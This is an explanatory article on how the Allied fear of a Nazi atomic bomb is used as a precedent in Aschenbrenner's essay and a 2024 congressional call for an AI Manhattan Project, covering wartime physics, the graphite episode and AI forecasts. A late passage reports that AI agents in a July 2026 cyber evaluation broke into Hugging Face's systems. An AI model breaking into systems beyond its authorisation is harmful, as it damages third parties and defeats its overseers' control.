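# The German Bomb as a Precedent in Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

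## What the Allies feared and what Germany was building, 1939–1945

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme, with Britain as junior partner, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Many of the scientists who pushed for it feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany turned out to have no serious bomb programme. Since 2024 a commission of the US Congress, several essayists and US officials have called for a Manhattan Project for artificial intelligence, or invoked the original one, to beat China. Critics cite the same history to argue that the Allies raced against nobody and that the world got nuclear weapons sooner than it had to. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists before those calls, drew the same lesson for AI. Both camps use the German-bomb precedent as evidence,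 meaning the wartime fear of a Nazi bomb and the later finding that Germany was not close to one.

The new proposals usually aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Some authors look further, to superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. The proposals call for a crash programme, a government-led effort with enough money, people and legal priority to reach one technical goal as fast as possible. The Manhattan Project is the standard example. Germany had a uranium project throughout the war, and much of the historical argument is about how far that project was from being a crash programme.

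### The first warnings

In December 1938 two Berlin chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, and their former colleague Lise Meitner explained the physics. Each split, or fission, releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. This chain reaction can run slowly to produce heat in a nuclear reactor, or run away in a fraction of a second in a bomb. Scientists published most of the early results openly. None of them wrote about weapons in print, but most understood that weapons were a possibility, according to the historian Mark Walker (2005) in *Eine Waffenschmiede?*, a German-language study of the physics institute at the centre of the German work.

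Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had emigrated to the United States, was among the first to act. He got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) thought it conceivable, "though much less certain" than a chain reaction, that uranium would yield extremely powerful bombs. He made modest requests for a contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of ore, and some funds for university laboratories. He mentioned Germany only at the end, where he gave two signs of its interest in uranium. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German diplomat, von Weizsäcker, belonged to a Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin where scientists were repeating some of the American uranium work.

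Einstein did not claim to know of a German plan for a bomb, though later retellings sometimes credit the émigrés with that knowledge. In August 1939 Germany hardly had such a plan. Its education ministry had started a small uranium group that spring, but by summer the army was drafting the group's physicists for the attack on Poland, which effectively doomed it, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. On 1 September the German Army Ordnance Office took over the research and released the physicists from service. By the time Roosevelt received Einstein's letter in mid-October, Einstein's inference was better supported than it had been by the evidence he gave.

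The more rigorous argument came from Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, England. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) set out how to build a bomb from uranium-235, the light isotope that makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. They knew of nobody else with the same idea, but because all the theoretical data had been published, they thought Germany might well be developing the weapon. Finding out would be hard, because a plant for separating uranium-235 need not be big enough to attract attention. They suggested watching the Czechoslovak uranium mines, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the movements of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the separation method they thought best.

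Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls argued in their 1940 memorandum that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb." Separating the uranium would take several months even if all went well, and Britain therefore could not wait until it knew that Germany had the weapon. They urged Britain to begin production at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. They doubted that the country could decently use it, because the radioactivity would kill so many civilians.

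The Frisch–Peierls memorandum's case for an early start holds even if there was no German programme. It requires only that one was possible, that there was no reliable way to rule it out, and that catching up would take too long to risk. Two of the numbers behind this reasoning were badly off. Frisch and Peierls put the minimum explosive quantity at about a pound, whereas the Americans had made about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by the time they had enough for their first uranium bomb. The plant was also conspicuous, and by the end of the war Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was using close to 1 percent of all American electricity. With the right figures, a British intelligence officer would have had a better chance of spotting a German uranium plant than the memorandum suggested, but would also have had to allow years rather than months for catching up, which strengthens the case for an early start.

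The memorandum led the British government to set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941. As late as May 1941, the American review committee was still describing a slow-neutron bomb, which would not have been an effective weapon.

Meanwhile, the émigrés were receiving reports from Germany. In April 1941 Rudolf Ladenburg, a German physicist in American exile, wrote to Lyman Briggs, the official in charge of the government's uranium work. He reported that a colleague just arrived from Berlin had brought a message that many German physicists under Werner Heisenberg, the country's leading theorist, were working hard on a uranium bomb, that Heisenberg himself was trying to delay the work, and that the United States should hurry. Two weeks later Szilard passed the news to another physicist. The sentence Walker quotes from Szilard's letter mentions the many physicists and the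 bomb but not Heisenberg's reluctance. Walker finds no support in the records for the story of deliberate delay, so leaving it out did not make Szilard's account less accurate.

Roosevelt approved an atomic programme on 9 October 1941, and large-scale funding followed. The Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker (2024) finds it hard to imagine that the US government would have spent so much without credible reports of the German project.

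### The Uranium Club

The reports were credible because Germany had begun a uranium project. The physicists whom Army Ordnance had gathered, soon known as the Uranium Club, first met on 16 September 1939. The Army also took control of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and put one of its own physicists, Kurt Diebner, in charge. Einstein had pointed to both this institute and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the diplomat's son, who worked there. Heisenberg joined as an adviser. In December 1939 he reported to the Army that a reactor was feasible, and that nearly pure uranium-235 would make an explosive several powers of ten stronger than existing ones. In July 1940 von Weizsäcker pointed to a second route. A running reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, which chemists could separate far more easily than uranium-235. Within a year he had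 applied for a patent that described a plutonium bomb.

Germany made slow progress on even the first step, a working reactor. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more readily, and the Army chose heavy water over graphite. In November 1941 Heisenberg estimated that a reactor would need five to ten tonnes of heavy water and the same amount of uranium metal. The world's only large heavy-water plant was in occupied Norway. At first it made ten kilograms a month, so five tonnes would have taken about forty years. A better process eventually raised output to 180 kilograms a month, but Allied sabotage and bombing repeatedly interrupted production.

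The Germans were also in no hurry. From mid-1940 until the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, most of them thought the war was as good as won, and Walker argues that neither the armed forces nor the Nazi leadership saw a need for wonder weapons. The scientists could work in a laboratory instead of fighting at the front, pursuing a promising goal that was still far off.

### The decision of 1942

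The German army's failure in the Russian winter led Army Ordnance to ask for a schedule for the first time. On 5 December 1941 it called in the directors of the institutes working on uranium and asked when nuclear weapons would be ready and whether they could help decide the war. In February 1942 Diebner and his colleagues delivered a long survey that covered both routes to an explosive and included a guess that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of material. Army Ordnance concluded, correctly for Germany but wrongly for the United States, that neither side would win the war with nuclear weapons, and it handed the project to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body.

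On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, and other senior figures that once a reactor existed it might be possible "one day" to make explosives a million times as powerful as any known. He said development would take years. He also played up American competition, arguing that the best laboratories in the United States were working on the problem, so Germany could hardly drop it, and that nuclear energy might suddenly decide the war with America if it lasted several more years. Weizsäcker had made a similar appeal the previous September, when he passed a Swedish newspaper report about an Allied bomb project to the German armed forces. Allied physicists were likewise telling their governments about a German lead.

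Accounts differ about who decided against a bomb, and when. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that Hitler made the decision in June 1942, and that Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, says the Reich's top leadership made it a few days before a physicists' gathering held between 4 and 10 June. The documents in Walker indicate that the Army made the judgement earlier, in the first weeks of 1942, and Hitler plays no part in Walker's account of it. The passages Walker prints from the June talk contain no estimate in years, though a figure may well have come up in the discussion.

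In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) dispute much of what Walker says about the scientists, but they too place the Army's withdrawal in the winter. They add that Speer concluded in June that a bomb was futile, and only then started the V-2 rocket programme. The safest reading is that Army Ordnance gave up on a wartime bomb early in 1942 and that Speer did not reverse this in June, when he could have. He continued to support the reactor work. Abandoning the bomb this way probably left less for a foreign spy to find than a decision by Hitler would have.

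Historians still disagree about whether the German scientists were trying to build a bomb. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, called the project a nuclear weapons programme whose members knew what they were doing. In his 2024 book he says the answer depends on what "try" means, since the state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required, while the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues dispute his claim about the scientists. They find that the February 1942 survey, which drew on 140 secret reports, shows no work on the physics of an explosion and none on plutonium since 1940, although its introduction and conclusion both praise plutonium as an explosive. Germany never produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, and they argue that no official could responsibly have committed large sums without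 one. They write that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed.

For the later arguments about AI this quarrel matters less than it might seem. Both parties agree that there was no crash programme.

Heisenberg gave his own explanation at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists in 1945 and recorded them through microphones in the walls. After the news of Hiroshima, he said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to advise the government to employ 120,000 men on the project. Weizsäcker suggested that they had not wanted, on principle, to succeed. Hahn did not believe him, and Erich Bagge, another of the ten, called the claim absurd as far as the rest of them were concerned. The men had reputations to protect by then, so neither Heisenberg's remark nor Weizsäcker's is strong evidence of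 motive, though Heisenberg's is at least consistent with what he told Speer.

### Two programmes side by side

Until the middle of 1942, German and American reactor work was at roughly the same stage. In Leipzig, Heisenberg and Robert Döpel had a small assembly that multiplied the neutrons they fed into it, and Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago reached the same point within weeks. The Americans then moved ahead, and Fermi had a self-sustaining reactor in December 1942. The German groups competed with each other for scarce uranium and heavy water, and Heisenberg kept using a design with layers of uranium plates after Diebner's team had shown that a lattice of cubes worked better. The last attempt came in the spring of 1945 at Haigerloch in south-western Germany, where the Berlin institute had moved to escape the bombing. That reactor, with about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water, came close to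 a self-sustaining reaction but did not reach it.

The figures below come from Popp and colleagues, apart from the institute's staff list, which is in Walker.

| | Manhattan Project | German uranium project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | about 2 billion dollars | about 10 million marks (an estimate) |
| People | about 125,000 at the peak, mid-1944 | 55 at the main institute, March 1944, with other groups elsewhere |
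| Uranium metal | 100,000 kg in a single reactor by late 1943 | about 13,700 kg made in the whole war |
| Self-sustaining reactor | December 1942 | never |
| Bombs produced | four, in about three years from August 1942 | none |

At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, Germany spent about one five-hundredth of what the United States did on its nuclear project. Popp and colleagues prefer to compare the burden on each economy, which puts the gap closer to two hundredfold. The electricity bill for one of the Oak Ridge plants, nearly 8 million dollars, roughly matched the cost of the entire German project. The 55 people at the Berlin institute included 18 physicists, three cleaners, a carpenter and a caretaker. Walker makes clear that the institute was only part of the project, so the full German workforce was larger, but no plausible total would come close to the American one.

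Germany did run a crash programme during the war, for the V-2 rocket. It cost about 2 billion marks and used some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced labourers, a third of whom died. The regime could therefore mount an effort of that size, but a similar effort might not have produced a bomb. Popp and colleagues think a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's reach. They think a few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944 if an aggressive project had begun by about mid-1940, though even then the odds were poor. Frisch and Peierls therefore look less foolish than the outcome suggests, because they wrote in March 1940, when a German decision to build a bomb could still have made a difference.

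The historian Rainer Karlsch argued in 2005 that Diebner's group built and tested a small nuclear device in the last months of the war. Walker accepted that some such test took place but left open whether it produced any nuclear reaction. Popp and colleagues call Karlsch's devices impossible. Even by Karlsch's account, the weapon was not comparable to the bombs dropped on Japan.

### What the Allies could know

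Most of this was unavailable at the time. The German secret reports stayed classified until the mid-1980s, and the Farm Hall transcripts came out in 1992. The text of Heisenberg's talk to Speer was in Russian archives, among papers that became available to the Max Planck Society only in 2004. An author can now write that Germany gave up in 1942, but no physicist in Chicago or Birmingham could have looked that up during the war.

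The Allies did have some evidence of what Germany was doing, though. German physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in open journals during the war, many of them by people whom a bomb project would have needed full time. Peierls followed this literature for the first few years and concluded that Germany had "no crash program". A survey he wrote in August 1942 with Klaus Fuchs, another German refugee in the British project, found little cause for alarm. Soviet scientists drew a similar conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg published during the war.

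The Allies may have had even better evidence. Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist who spied for the British in Berlin, was at that physicists' gathering in June 1942 and, according to Military History Now, learned there that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb. According to the same article, the Allied agencies that had such news failed to share it. A popular article is weak evidence for such an important claim, but if it is right, someone on the Allied side knew that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb two months before the Manhattan Project formally began.

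The Germans could have planted any of these clues. Fuchs had warned in late 1941 that a reassuring German paper on isotope separation might be a "blind". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, studied a newly published German paper which, taken at face value, showed that the Germans were very far behind. He wrote to a security officer that the ignorance in it might be feigned. Popp and colleagues, who found the letter, grant that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated the journals as proof. In 1942 a well-informed Allied scientist could reasonably think a German crash programme unlikely but could not rule it out, and by the logic of Frisch and Peierls that possibility was reason enough to carry on.

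The Allies got better proof only after they invaded Europe. In the autumn of 1944 a special US Army unit code-named Alsos followed the troops towards Germany to find out how far the Germans had got. Its scientific head was the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit. In late November the unit reached Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had been a professor. He had left, but Goudsmit learned from his papers that the German physicists were still struggling to get a reactor to work and had no bomb in prospect. The first big plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, had started up two months earlier, and the first test of an atomic bomb was eight months away. One professor's letters did not cover every laboratory in Germany, so Alsos kept looking. The following spring, around the institute's last refuge in Hechingen, it dug up hidden uranium and heavy water and recovered the scientific reports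 from a cesspit. It found no trace of even a preliminary stage of bomb development. Heisenberg, by then in custody, still believed that he was ahead of the Americans and offered to help them.

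## Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the United States would soon run a government project to build superintelligence. He also used Germany's failure to build the bomb to argue that American laboratories should protect their secrets at once, as the physicists had protected theirs from Germany.

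### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner began by extrapolating from recent progress in AI. The computing power that companies used to train their largest models had been growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms had contributed a similar gain. Models had also improved through what he called unhobbling, which meant giving them tools and room to work so that they could carry out tasks and not just chat. He compared GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student. If the trends held, he expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027, which would produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

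Automating AI research matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument, because a company could run millions of copies of a model that can do the work. He thought those copies might make a decade of algorithmic progress in about a year and so get from AGI to superintelligence. The objection he took most seriously was that the copies would have to share limited computing power for their experiments. He answered that much better researchers would waste far fewer experiments, and he settled for a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in research effort. Nobody could test that figure in 2024, and the speed of the later developments he predicted depends on it.

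He then argues that superintelligence would decide wars. His example is the Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. If superintelligence packed decades of military research into a few years, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, perhaps enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them. Other writers on AI call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage. He also wants a lead for safety, because he worries about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. He thinks a country two years ahead could stop for six months to fix a problem without losing its lead, while a country two months ahead could not.

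Aschenbrenner's claims about China, the rival in his essay, are weaker than its tone suggests. In 2024 he thought the Chinese leadership probably had not yet grasped what AGI would mean and was not yet spying as hard as it could. He saw American laboratories as well ahead, but thought China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster and by stealing the algorithms. He therefore argued that Americans should plan for an all-out Chinese effort whether or not one had begun. Frisch and Peierls also reasoned from what a rival could do in 1940. The Allies then raced a country that had no crash programme, and Aschenbrenner does not discuss how Americans would find out if they were doing so again.

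From all this he predicts that a government effort, which he calls The Project, will be under way by 2027 or 2028. The chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness* describes the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriating trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. The Project would not require outright nationalisation. It could be a joint venture that dealt with the Defense Department the way Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He says he is mainly describing what will happen, whether or not it is good, but he also calls The Project the only sane option and says an early start would be better than a late one, so the essay is also advocacy.

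### AI researchers in Szilard's place

Aschenbrenner backs the prediction with the history of the bomb. Perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, see what is coming, he writes, and they may end up as an odd footnote or go down in history like Szilard, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, another Hungarian émigré physicist. The chapter on superintelligence ends with a fuller account of Szilard, who conceived of a chain reaction in 1933 and could convince nobody. After the discovery of fission he argued for secrecy, while Fermi, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and most of their colleagues thought it prudent to play the danger down. In the comparison, the AI researchers who expect an intelligence explosion are like Szilard, and people who find the idea too strange to plan for are like Bohr.

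American officials were slow to back the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter the government formed an advisory committee, but Fermi waited months for 6,000 dollars, and Szilard believed that official sluggishness delayed the work by at least a year. Aschenbrenner writes that the British government concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, that the American committee ignored its report for months, and that a full-scale effort began in December. In fact the British committee reported in July and Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October, so the Americans acted on the report faster than he allows. His general pattern still holds, since scientists changed their minds as measurements came in and the government then acted. He expects the same for AI in about 2026 or 2027, after the first frightening demonstrations. He compares the likely speed of this change to early 2020, when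 the mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows a few weeks before Congress appropriated trillions of dollars for the pandemic.

Germany does not fit this pattern. Heisenberg told the German Army in 1939 that a bomb was possible in principle, and in 1942 the Army gave up anyway. Expert agreement that a weapon is possible is not enough to produce a crash programme. Officials also have to believe that the weapon will arrive soon enough to matter and that they can afford it. The essay argues at length that both are true of AI, but the American bomb project alone cannot show that officials will agree.

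### The graphite story

The German programme comes up several times in the essay, mostly in connection with secrecy. The chapter on laboratory security opens with a passage from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, in which Teller recalls urging Bohr to keep fission results from the Nazis and Bohr insisting that secrecy must never enter physics. A few pages later, Aschenbrenner asks the reader to imagine that the Nazis had got an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. His point is that a finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that a thief could copy.

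The chapter ends with the example its argument most depends on. By Aschenbrenner's account, Fermi had new measurements in the autumn of 1940 suggesting that graphite, a dense crystalline form of carbon, would work in a reactor. Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper and then gave in. Early in 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it would absorb too many neutrons. The Germans had no American figure to check his against, so they turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner, citing Rhodes, calls "a decisive wrong path that ultimately doomed the German nuclear weapons effort."

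Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, which mostly captures neutrons without splitting. Fission releases fast neutrons. As they slow down, they pass through a band of energies at which uranium-238 captures them very readily, but once they are slow enough, they split uranium-235 so easily that the little of it in natural uranium can be enough to sustain a chain reaction. A reactor designer therefore wants the neutrons to leave the uranium while they are fast, slow down in a separate material called the moderator, and then return to the uranium. The moderator consists of light atoms because a neutron loses more energy when it bounces off a light nucleus than off a heavy one.

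Each neutron collides with atoms in the moderator many times and may be captured each time. Natural uranium has few neutrons to spare, so the chance of capture must be tiny. Ordinary water captures too many, which left heavy water and very pure carbon, as Heisenberg told the Army in his first reports.

Physicists express these risks as cross sections, the target area a nucleus presents to a neutron, measured in barns. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values. For slow neutrons, they put carbon's capture cross section at about 0.003 barns. Boron's is 767 barns, so a single boron atom among a million carbon atoms raises the graphite's capture by a fifth to a quarter. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, a residue of oil or coal that contains some boron. Very high heat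 drives off most other impurities, but boron stays, partly as a hard carbide and partly as single atoms lodged in the carbon crystal, so graphite pure enough for any industrial electrode could still ruin a reactor.

### What Bothe got wrong

In January 1941 Bothe and his colleague Peter Jensen built a sphere of tightly packed graphite bricks from Siemens, the purest carbon that Germany made in bulk, around a source of neutrons. They measured how far the neutrons typically got before something captured them. This distance, the diffusion length L, gives the capture cross section σₐ by the formula

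σₐ = 1 / (3 N² σₛ L²)

where N is the number of atoms in a unit of volume and σₛ is the scattering cross section, which expresses how readily a neutron bounces. A shorter distance means more capture. Bothe found about 36 centimetres, which gave 9.2 millibarns. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in several countries, gives about 50 centimetres as the correct value. Because the length enters the formula as a square, the difference implies that Bothe's graphite captured neutrons about twice as readily as good graphite does.

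Bothe then tried to separate the carbon's share from that of the impurities. He burned a sample and found that the ash accounted for 1.7 millibarns, which left about 7.5 for pure carbon. Heisenberg had predicted 3. The German theorist Karl-Heinz Höcker had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe concluded that even the best carbon could hardly serve as a moderator.

The subtraction misled him because much of the boron in graphite escapes as gas when it burns, so the ash no longer held most of what he was looking for. A spectroscopic test by a colleague in Berlin had also found no boron in graphite, and nobody fully understood how boron escapes until the 1950s. He also used a scattering cross section of 4 barns, as Heisenberg had, when the right figure was about 4.9, and this inflated his result by about a fifth. Heisenberg later blamed air between the bricks. Park and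 colleagues rule that out, because 1 percent of air would have more than doubled the true figure, and the measurement shows no such increase.

The corrected scattering value gives 7.7 millibarns for the Siemens graphite, just under Höcker's limit. Bothe was wrong about carbon, but his result was nearly right for the only graphite he could get in quantity.

The Americans faced the same puzzle. About two weeks before Bothe's experiment, Fermi burned graphite from the Speer company and found less than half the neutron capture implied by the manufacturers' boron measurement. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping in the smoke. A physicist at National Carbon, the largest American producer, told him the loss would be small and not worth pursuing. In February 1941 Szilard wrote that work on beryllium and heavy water looked more promising than work on graphite.

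American graphite got better because of a lucky supply of raw material. Speer, a small Pennsylvania firm, had discovered that petroleum coke from the nearby Kendall refinery contained unusually little boron. In May 1942 a test pile of Speer's graphite reached a multiplication factor of 0.995, where 1 means a self-sustaining reaction. The government then gave graphite the highest priority in war production and commandeered National Carbon's capacity. The company raised its furnaces from 2,400 to about 3,000 degrees and ran them for twice as long. The last shipment reached Chicago on 2 December 1942, the day Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction. Siemens had also used American petroleum coke, but those imports stopped in January 1940. It then increasingly used coal-based substitutes, while German steelworks were already short of coke.

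### Whether secrecy decided the outcome

If Fermi had published, Bothe would have seen a figure for pure carbon of 3.0 millibarns, from an experiment that Park and colleagues date to April 1940. They think the number was so low partly because of Fermi's own errors. Even so, it would have agreed with Heisenberg's prediction and might have led Bothe to look for impurities. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, found them anyway, and in April 1941 he reported about seven atoms of boron per million in the Siemens graphite. Bothe apparently never saw the result. The Army did see it and acknowledged the boron in its review of February 1942, but still rejected graphite because it judged that nobody could make carbon any purer.

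Aschenbrenner's version depends on the Germans failing to correct an error about graphite because they lacked American data. They had corrected the important part within months, but this made no difference. Park and colleagues conclude that graphite was out of reach for Germany in 1942 because the country lacked clean coke.

Other historians think the Germans had more choice. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, written before their 2026 article with Reed, find the decision against carbon "not scientifically compelling" and think it delayed the project by two years. They cite 1947 letters in which Siemens told Heisenberg that purer graphite would have been no problem, and a 1980 analysis which found that a larger pile would have worked even with Bothe's inaccurate figure. Park and colleagues suspect that the Siemens manager was thinking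 of high-temperature purification, which does not remove boron. They also cite a 1980 calculation, probably the same one, as evidence that the pile would have been impractically large. Park and colleagues have the better argument on the chemistry, since neither high heat nor any other method known at the time could have cleaned the Siemens graphite.

Popp and de Klerk show that carbon could be used as a moderator in forms other than graphite. In the spring of 1940 Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice, which is frozen carbon dioxide, to try as a moderator. He asked the other groups for all the uranium they had, but they lent him only 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. A recent calculation suggests that 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide would have been enough for a chain reaction. American secrecy had nothing to do with the failure, which came before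 Bothe had measured his graphite. Heavy water was also physically a good choice. Höcker calculated that, for the same mass of uranium, it multiplied neutrons ten times better than carbon, but it was hard to get enough of it from Norway.

One important American result did reach Germany, and it is a cleaner test of the secrecy argument. In 1940 the Berkeley physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their evidence for plutonium, and the journal reached Berlin by July or August. Popp and de Klerk report that in 1942 Heisenberg turned down Speer's offer to build cyclotrons, the machines Germany would have needed to make and study the element. They infer that the physicists held back deliberately to avoid attracting political interest, but Walker's reading of the records goes against this guess. Germany had a published clue to the easier route to a bomb, and nobody there followed it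 up.

Even with a working graphite reactor, Germany would still have needed large reactors and a chemical plant to make plutonium for a bomb, and no German authority tried to build either. Secrecy about graphite may have confused the Germans for some months, but the Army's decision of 1942 and the shortage of materials do far more to explain why Germany did not build a bomb.

### What the essay takes from Germany

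Aschenbrenner treats the history as proof that the early alarmists were right, that secrecy came "just in time" to keep Germany off the trail, and that a state which mobilises late can still win. His passages on Germany do not mention that the German Army had given up on a wartime bomb before the Manhattan Project formally began. He comes closest when he writes that without Szilard's last appeal the German project might have been a much more formidable competitor, which implies that it was not a formidable one.

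Aschenbrenner can concede that Germany was weak without hurting his argument, because he attributes that weakness to American secrecy and treats it as a reason for secrecy now. But if Germany was weak mostly for reasons of its own, its weakness is no evidence for secrecy. The Allies may then have overestimated their rival, which is awkward for Aschenbrenner because he has already granted that China in 2024 was not yet trying its hardest.

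The Soviet Union would have been a better precedent for Aschenbrenner. Klaus Fuchs, who had surveyed the German literature with Peierls in 1942, worked at Los Alamos and passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a copy. The Soviet Union really was trying to build a bomb, and the theft helped. But Fuchs stole the design from a government project with military guards, so the example also counts against the idea that a government project solves the problem of theft.

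Security is still the best part of the essay's case for a government project. If China stole an automated AI researcher, it could begin its own intelligence explosion and wipe out any American lead. Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's estimate that even a crash effort by private companies to improve security would probably fail if stealing the weights became China's first priority. He wants data centres with no outside connection, researchers who work in sealed rooms under constant vetting, and several people's approval before anyone runs code. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the American consultancy Gladstone AI, examines how anyone could secure such a project against theft, sabotage and the AI systems it was building, a question that does not depend on the graphite example.

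### Whether a government project has to come

The essay says The Project is inevitable, which assumes that military importance leads to government control. Most militarily important technologies have not followed that pattern. A country without electricity would lose any modern war, but no government developed electricity through a secret project. The same goes for steel, explosives and computing. The state buys them, often as one customer among many, and guards the last few stages, such as the design of a particular engine, while the rest of the industry stays open. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the government oversees an unusually large share of the work that goes into them.

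Much therefore depends on whether an advanced AI model is more like a finished bomb or electric current. Aschenbrenner's own account of unhobbling, which stresses that raw models are clumsy until someone adds tools and context, favours the second comparison. He gives the example of a test of real software repairs on which GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the problems, while an agent built around such a model solved 14 to 23 percent. If the military value lies mostly in these additions, the government can guard them and buy the model like any other customer.

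Aschenbrenner's best answer is the automated researcher. A model that could improve its successors without much help would need few additions, and a thief who copied it would have nearly everything. This argument holds for the last stage of his forecast, but it gives the state much less reason to take over anything earlier, and he wants it to act a couple of years before then.

He also defines the project loosely. Boeing built the B-29 bomber, which he notes cost more than the Manhattan Project, and later used the military technology for airliners. If a contract of that kind counts as The Project, his prediction is fairly likely to come true, but it has little to do with Los Alamos.

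### The forecasts against events to October 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the physical build-out have held up well. He expected the largest training cluster of about 2026 to draw around a gigawatt. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, put the largest data center in operation at about 946 megawatts. He also thought total investment in AI might pass a trillion dollars a year by 2027. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, reported that those four companies alone planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, though not all of that goes to AI.

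Aschenbrenner tentatively predicted a "proto-automated-engineer" with blind spots for 2026 or 2027, which would speed up AI research by 1.5 to 2 times. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurement, it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still setting the priorities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. This is close to Aschenbrenner's description of an engineer with blind spots, and it leaves open whether AGI will arrive in 2027.

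He also expected a demonstration that would frighten officials, such as autonomous hacking. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents had taken part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

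Washington has not yet responded as it did in 1941. In September, leading companies agreed to voluntary internal controls and outside audits, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In October the president named an official to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The laboratories remain separate, competing companies. Aschenbrenner's window runs to 2028, so his central prediction is still unresolved. He expected Washington to start asking in about 2026 or 2027 whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project, but a congressional commission recommended one in November 2024, five months after he published.

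## The congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI, 2024

The recommendation came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that cannot carry out its own proposals. Congress created it in October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and required it to report every year on how trade with China affects American national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its members. In the ChinaTalk interview *The China Commission's Report*, commissioner Michael Kuiken compared congressional staff to people in a boat who have to watch the nearest alligator, while the Commission watches the horizon.

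The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission heard 59 expert witnesses at six public hearings for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) and received other briefings, some classified. All 12 members voted to submit the report, which went to Congress on 19 November 2024. It contained 32 recommendations, and the AGI programme came first among the ten that the members thought most important. The second was to end duty-free entry for parcels worth less than 800 dollars. The members voted on the whole package, so the unanimous vote does not show that all 12 thought an AGI programme more urgent than the rest.

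### The terms

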